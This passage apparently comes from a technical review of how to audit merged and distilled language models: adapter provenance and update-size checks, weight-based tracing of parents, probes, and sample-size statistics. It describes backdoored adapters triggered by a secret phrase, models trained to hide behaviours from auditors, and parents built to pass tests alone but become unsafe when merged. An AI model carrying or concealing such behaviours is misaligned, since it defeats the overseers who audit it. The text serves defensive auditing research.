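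Distillation should also change which unintended behaviours reach the final model. A merge adds part of a specialist's update to the weights, which can affect the answer to any prompt. Motif 3 and MNN-Pocket instead send each training question to the teacher for its field, so a mathematics specialist that gives bad medical advice would never teach the student medicine. This protection is only partial because the teachers and the student share a starting model, and in experiments on subliminal learning, traits spread most readily through unrelated data when the models had the same starting point.

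The published results provide little evidence about unintended traits. DeepSeek-V4's benchmark tables cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and agent tasks, and the recovery rates in *Branch and Consolidate* measure skills that the developers set out to keep. Solar Open 2 has specialists for safety and for abstention among its twelve teachers, so its developers at least set out to carry over these behaviours. To detect unintended traits, a developer would need to run the same broad behavioural tests on each specialist and on the final model.

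## How much an audit can reveal about a merged model

An auditor can check where a merged model's parents came from, how large their updates are, how the merged model behaves, and what its internal representations contain. The first two checks take little compute because they don't require running a model, but they don't show how the merged model will behave. Behavioural tests show this only for the prompts tested. Measuring the model's internal representations may reveal something those prompts didn't bring out, but researchers have barely tried this on merged models.

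### Origin and size

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks for public adapters. The first compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the one the developer plans to use. The second calculates the length of the adapter's whole update,

length = √(‖s₁B₁A₁‖² + … + ‖sₘBₘAₘ‖²)

with one term for each of the m weight matrices that the adapter changes, and s for its fixed scale. An adapter passes if the base models match and the length is above 1.

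Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and randomly sampled 40 for each model. Only six of the 80 (7.5 per cent) passed both checks, all of them for Llama. Eighteen didn't load. Of the 62 that did, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had updates close to zero. Three further samples of 40, for two smaller Llama models and a Qwen model, had pass rates of 7.5 to 12.5 per cent.

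The 7.5 per cent describes the risk for someone who picks adapters from search results without opening the configuration file. It doesn't mean that more than 90 per cent of public adapters are defective, because a search for Mistral adapters mostly returns ones for versions 0.1 and 0.2, which may work well on those versions.

The size threshold may also matter more than Aharon and colleagues suggest. Of the 35 Llama adapters that loaded, 15 had the wrong base and 10 had near-zero updates. Only six of the remaining ten passed, perhaps because the other four had updates that were small but not near zero. The paper says that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 would have accepted the same four adapters for its merging experiments, but one of those has a length of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5.

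In those experiments, Aharon and colleagues added adapters to Llama 3.1 at full strength. They used the four that had passed and two that had failed, one with a near-zero update and one made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1.

| Adapters in the merge | GSM8K accuracy, % | HumanEval accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Four that passed | 61.5 | 47.6 |
| Four that passed, plus the near-zero one | 61.2 | 47.6 |
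| Four that passed, plus the Llama 3 one | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| Two that passed and both that failed | 49.1 | 40.2 |

Replacing two of the good adapters with the two that failed increased the drop in GSM8K score from 9.2 to 21.7 points. The near-zero adapter had almost no effect, so the adapter made for the wrong base model accounts for nearly all the difference. A researcher who had not checked the adapters would have blamed the merge rule for more than twice the damage it caused.

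It is less clear that the wrong base was the reason. The Llama 3 adapter's update has a length of 46, compared with 16.6 for the largest of the four good adapters and less than 2 for the other three. Large updates can ruin a merge even when the base is right, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Aharon and colleagues don't report how the adapter performs on Llama 3 itself, or on Llama 3.1 at a reduced scale, so it might have damaged any model. An upper limit on update size would also have caught this adapter. Merging at full strength also exaggerates the harm. When Aharon and colleagues halved the updates of the four good adapters, the merge scored 70.5 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as the base model.

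The origin check relies on text that nobody verifies. The Llama 3 adapter's web page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, and only the configuration file named the right model. Requiring an exact name match can also reject a good adapter, because several accounts may host copies of the same base model. Aharon and colleagues used a copy of Llama 3.1 from an account other than Meta's.

Passing both checks doesn't show that an adapter is useful or harmless. Applied alone, the code adapter lowered the HumanEval score by 3 points. The mathematics adapter raised the MATH-500 score by 1 point, less than the standard error of 1.6, and lowered GSM8K by 4.7 points. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter with a backdoor can pass, and the misaligned medical adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged would probably pass too, since they have the right base and a substantial update.

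### Tracing the parents from the weights

An auditor often doesn't know which models were merged. Hugging Face has a field for a model's base, but filling it in is optional. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the site's models document no parentage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of models had a model card, the usual page of documentation, but a card doesn't have to list the parent models. Research on model lineages can also lose this information. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the most-downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting merges several times in its statistics.

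Bin Adil and Aamir's tool works out the parents and their mixing weights from a sample of the merged model's weights. It reads about 524,000 entries from each large weight matrix, always from the same positions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. If a merged model is a weighted sum of its parents, each sampled entry is the same weighted sum of the parents' corresponding entries, so the tool can look for the mixing weights that best fit the sample.

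The two updates from the earlier example, (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.6, 0.9), show how this works. Suppose that a merged model's update is (0.5, −0.46, 0.34). The first two entries give the equations

0.8w₁ − 0.2w₂ = 0.5 and −0.4w₁ − 0.6w₂ = −0.46

which have the solution w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.3. The third entry is a check: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. With half a million entries the fit can tolerate a good deal of noise, such as the noise from DARE. Subtracting the base model first is essential. The parents' full weights are nearly identical, with cosines of 0.99 or more, so many different mixtures would fit them about equally well. Their updates usually point in different directions.

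Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on three public models descended from Mistral-7B. The first was a SLERP merge whose mixing weights varied by layer. The recovered weights for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. The second was a DARE-TIES merge of three parents with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The third, AlphaMonarch-7B, was a fine-tuned descendant of the second. The tool assigned the second model a weight of 1.000 and two decoys weights of about zero.

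The tool nevertheless classified the second model as "ambiguous" rather than as a merge. It reports a merge only if a mixture of candidates explains at least 30 per cent of the difference that the best single candidate leaves unexplained. For this model the figure was 22 per cent, partly because DARE had added so much noise. A model that isn't a merge can reach about 25 per cent by chance, so a lower threshold would produce false reports. The tool can therefore recover a recipe more reliably than it can show that a model is a merge.

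The tool also needs a list of candidate parents. When AlphaMonarch's real parent was missing from the list, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to one of its grandparents. An auditor with an incomplete list could mistake this result for the actual merge recipe. Heavy further training can also make an audit harder. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based measures showed much lower similarity between some heavily fine-tuned models and their originals, although a measure based on the models' computations stayed close to 1. Comparing weights also cannot reveal distillation. If a developer trains a student model on the outputs of twelve specialists, an auditor may be able to identify the student's starting model but not the specialists.

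For a model trained on mixed data, the corresponding task is to estimate the share of each kind of data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this using 15 points on the line between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's. At each point, it calculates how training on sample texts from each category would change the weights, and measures how closely that change points towards the fine-tuned model. The change should point towards it more closely for categories that made up more of the training data. A small neural network then converts these measurements into shares.

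The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.4 for always guessing equal shares. But the categories were the classes of a single dataset, such as news topics, and the method needs sample texts from each category. An auditor who doesn't suspect insecure code won't include it as a category. Even if the auditor did include it, an average error of 4.6 points is about as large as the 5 per cent share of insecure code that still left some misalignment in GPT-4o.

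### Behaviour and internal representations

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, examined the behaviour and internal representations of the same merged models. They merged the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with the mathematics version, and separately with the code version, using averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. They measured behaviour with benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and general knowledge, and internal representations with more than 160 tests of linguistic knowledge. Each test trains a simple classifier to predict a linguistic property from the signals in the model's last layer. If the classifier does well, the signals contain information about that property.

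On the benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their parents, but they did worse than both on hard mathematics problems. SLERP gave the best results, while TIES and DARE-TIES often produced merges that were worse than either parent. But in the linguistic tests for morphology (the structure of words) and syntax, the classifiers often did better with a merged model's signals than with either parent's. This happened under nearly all the merging rules when Sigrist and Waldis merged the instruction and mathematics versions.

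The two kinds of measurement also ranked the models differently. Even for morphology and syntax, where the link was strongest, the correlations with benchmark scores were only 0.14 to 0.33. These figures are imprecise. If they come from the ten merges and their three parents, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The results don't rule out a fairly close relationship, but they don't justify using one measurement in place of the other.

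A classifier can also find information that the model doesn't use, so better information about syntax in the last layer doesn't mean that the model writes better sentences, let alone that it is safer. An audit for harmful behaviour would need to measure something closer to that behaviour, such as the toxic-character direction in GPT-4o, which became more active before any misaligned answers appeared. Such a direction may also remain active in a merged model after misaligned answers have become too rare to notice, but this needs testing.

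Other methods look for hidden behaviour in the update. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned many copies of a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code. Some copies had a backdoor that made their code send its web requests to the wrong address when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. A script listed the tokens that each update affected most, and a language model read the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 copies with the backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. Even with this accuracy, if only one update in 100 had a backdoor, about 72 per cent of the flagged updates would be clean.

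The method flagged none of the 48 adapters with a backdoor. A simpler comparison worked much better. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned copy on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the language model flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned copies. An auditor may therefore learn more by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each token than by reading their answers, because the probabilities can shift well before an answer changes. Bulut didn't test merged models, in which averaging would shrink the shift.

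Larger language models can't yet reliably read adapters directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model had to decide from the weights alone which of two adapters contained a backdoor. It was right 13 times out of 32 at one setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one, while guessing would average 16. It never identified the secret keyword or the behaviour.

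An auditor can also train a model to describe its own fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced an adapter that a researcher adds to a fine-tuned model before asking the model what the fine-tuning changed. The model answers in ordinary language. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved the adapter by adding merged models to its training examples. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had learned not to admit. The share of answers that pointed towards the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 15 to about 20 per cent.

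Four in five answers were therefore still unhelpful, though an auditor can ask many questions. The AuditBench models were also fine-tuned copies, not merges. In the corresponding training runs, every merged example was an equal mix of two models, and the prompt stated that two behaviours were present. An auditor would rarely know this, and a behaviour with a mixing weight of 0.1 may be much harder to describe than one with a weight of 0.5.

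### Why testing the parents is not enough

Even if an auditor tests every parent and finds nothing wrong, the merged model could still be worse than all of them, as with the Mistral merges that were less safe than either parent. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may behave unsafely in ways their parents don't, and that nobody can test every possible input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *From Purity to Peril* that someone can deliberately build parents that pass tests individually but are unsafe once merged.

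Testing every possible merge in advance isn't practical. Twelve parents can form 4,083 combinations of two or more models (2¹² = 4,096, minus the empty set and the twelve single models). If the mixing weights can vary in steps of 0.1, the number rises to 352,704 for a single merge rule. Predictors of failed merges can shorten the list, but they identify merges that lose ability, not merges that become harmful.

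Dilution makes the tests themselves more expensive. If a behaviour appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, the number of answers must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a parent shows the behaviour in 20 per cent of its answers, an auditor needs 14 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If merging reduces the rate to 2 per cent, the auditor needs 149. A tenfold reduction is realistic, since Zhou and Rodolà's medical parent on Qwen kept 10 per cent of its broad misalignment when its harmless partner had a mixing weight of 0.4. At 149 answers per merge, checking all 4,083 merges for this one behaviour would take more than 600,000 answers.

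Those answers have to be independent, which repeated answers to the same question are not. Suppose a merged model misbehaves every time on 2 per cent of questions and never on the rest. An auditor who asks eight questions 1,000 times each collects 8,000 answers but has only a 15 per cent chance of including a question that triggers the behaviour. Asking 149 different questions once each gives a 95 per cent chance. Even this assumes the questions resemble the ones users will ask. If the misbehaviour depends on a particular format or subject, the model can pass any number of questions that lack that feature.

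Grading errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a language model grades the answers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the good ones as harmful, a perfectly safe model has a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 149 answers. The auditor has to read the flagged answers or compare their number with the base model's.

It is still worth testing the parent models, because a behaviour is easiest to find before merging dilutes it. Fourteen answers from a parent can reveal what to look for in the merged model, where a general search might miss it. The tests should include questions from the field the parent was fine-tuned on, since broad misalignment can fade before harmful behaviour in that field does.

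### What to record and what to test

A useful record would let someone else rebuild the merged model exactly. Aharon and colleagues list a checksum for each adapter file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) collects details such as a model's base, datasets, version code, evaluation results and licence. A merged model needs these details for every parent, along with information about the merge:

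- **Files:** the exact version and checksum of the base model, the tokeniser and each parent.
- **Parents' training:** the data, the training method and the names of any models that generated the data. If a parent is itself a merge, the record should include its parents too.
- **Merge:** the formula as the software applies it, the mixing weights for each layer, the scale, any trimming and the random seed. For adapters, it should say whether the developer averaged updates or factors.
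- **Later changes:** any training after the merge, with its data.
- **Tests:** the questions, system prompt, software version and judge, and the results for the base model, every parent and the merged model.

The random seed and software version are easy to leave out. Aharon and colleagues' DARE merge of the four good adapters scored 62.2 per cent on GSM8K in one run and 58.0 per cent in a later one. They attribute differences between the two sets of runs to updated test software, but simply adding the same four updates gave a slightly higher score in the later run. A different random draw may therefore have contributed to DARE's lower score.

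The test plan can follow the order in which problems are cheapest to find:

1. Confirm the base model and checksums, and measure the updates. Investigate any that are close to zero or much larger than the rest.
2. Test the base model and each parent on the same questions. These should cover the skills the developer wants, refusals of harmful requests, general questions, harmful advice in each parent's field, and prompts that resemble each parent's training data.
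3. Choose the merge rule and mixing weights using separate questions. Aharon and colleagues set aside 200 GSM8K training questions for such choices and kept the 1,319 test questions for the final results.
4. Run all the tests from step 2 on the chosen merge, at its final mixing weights and with the system prompt that users will have.
5. Compare the merged model's token probabilities and internal signals with those of the base model and the parents. Where they differ unexpectedly, write more questions.
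6. Repeat the behavioural tests after any further training or change in the mixing weights.

The number of questions in step 4 should depend on how rare harmful answers have to be. If none of 149 independent answers is harmful, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 2 per cent. That may be enough for a research model with few users. But if a model answers a million questions a day, a rate just under 2 per cent could mean almost 20,000 harmful answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 independent answers, none of them harmful.
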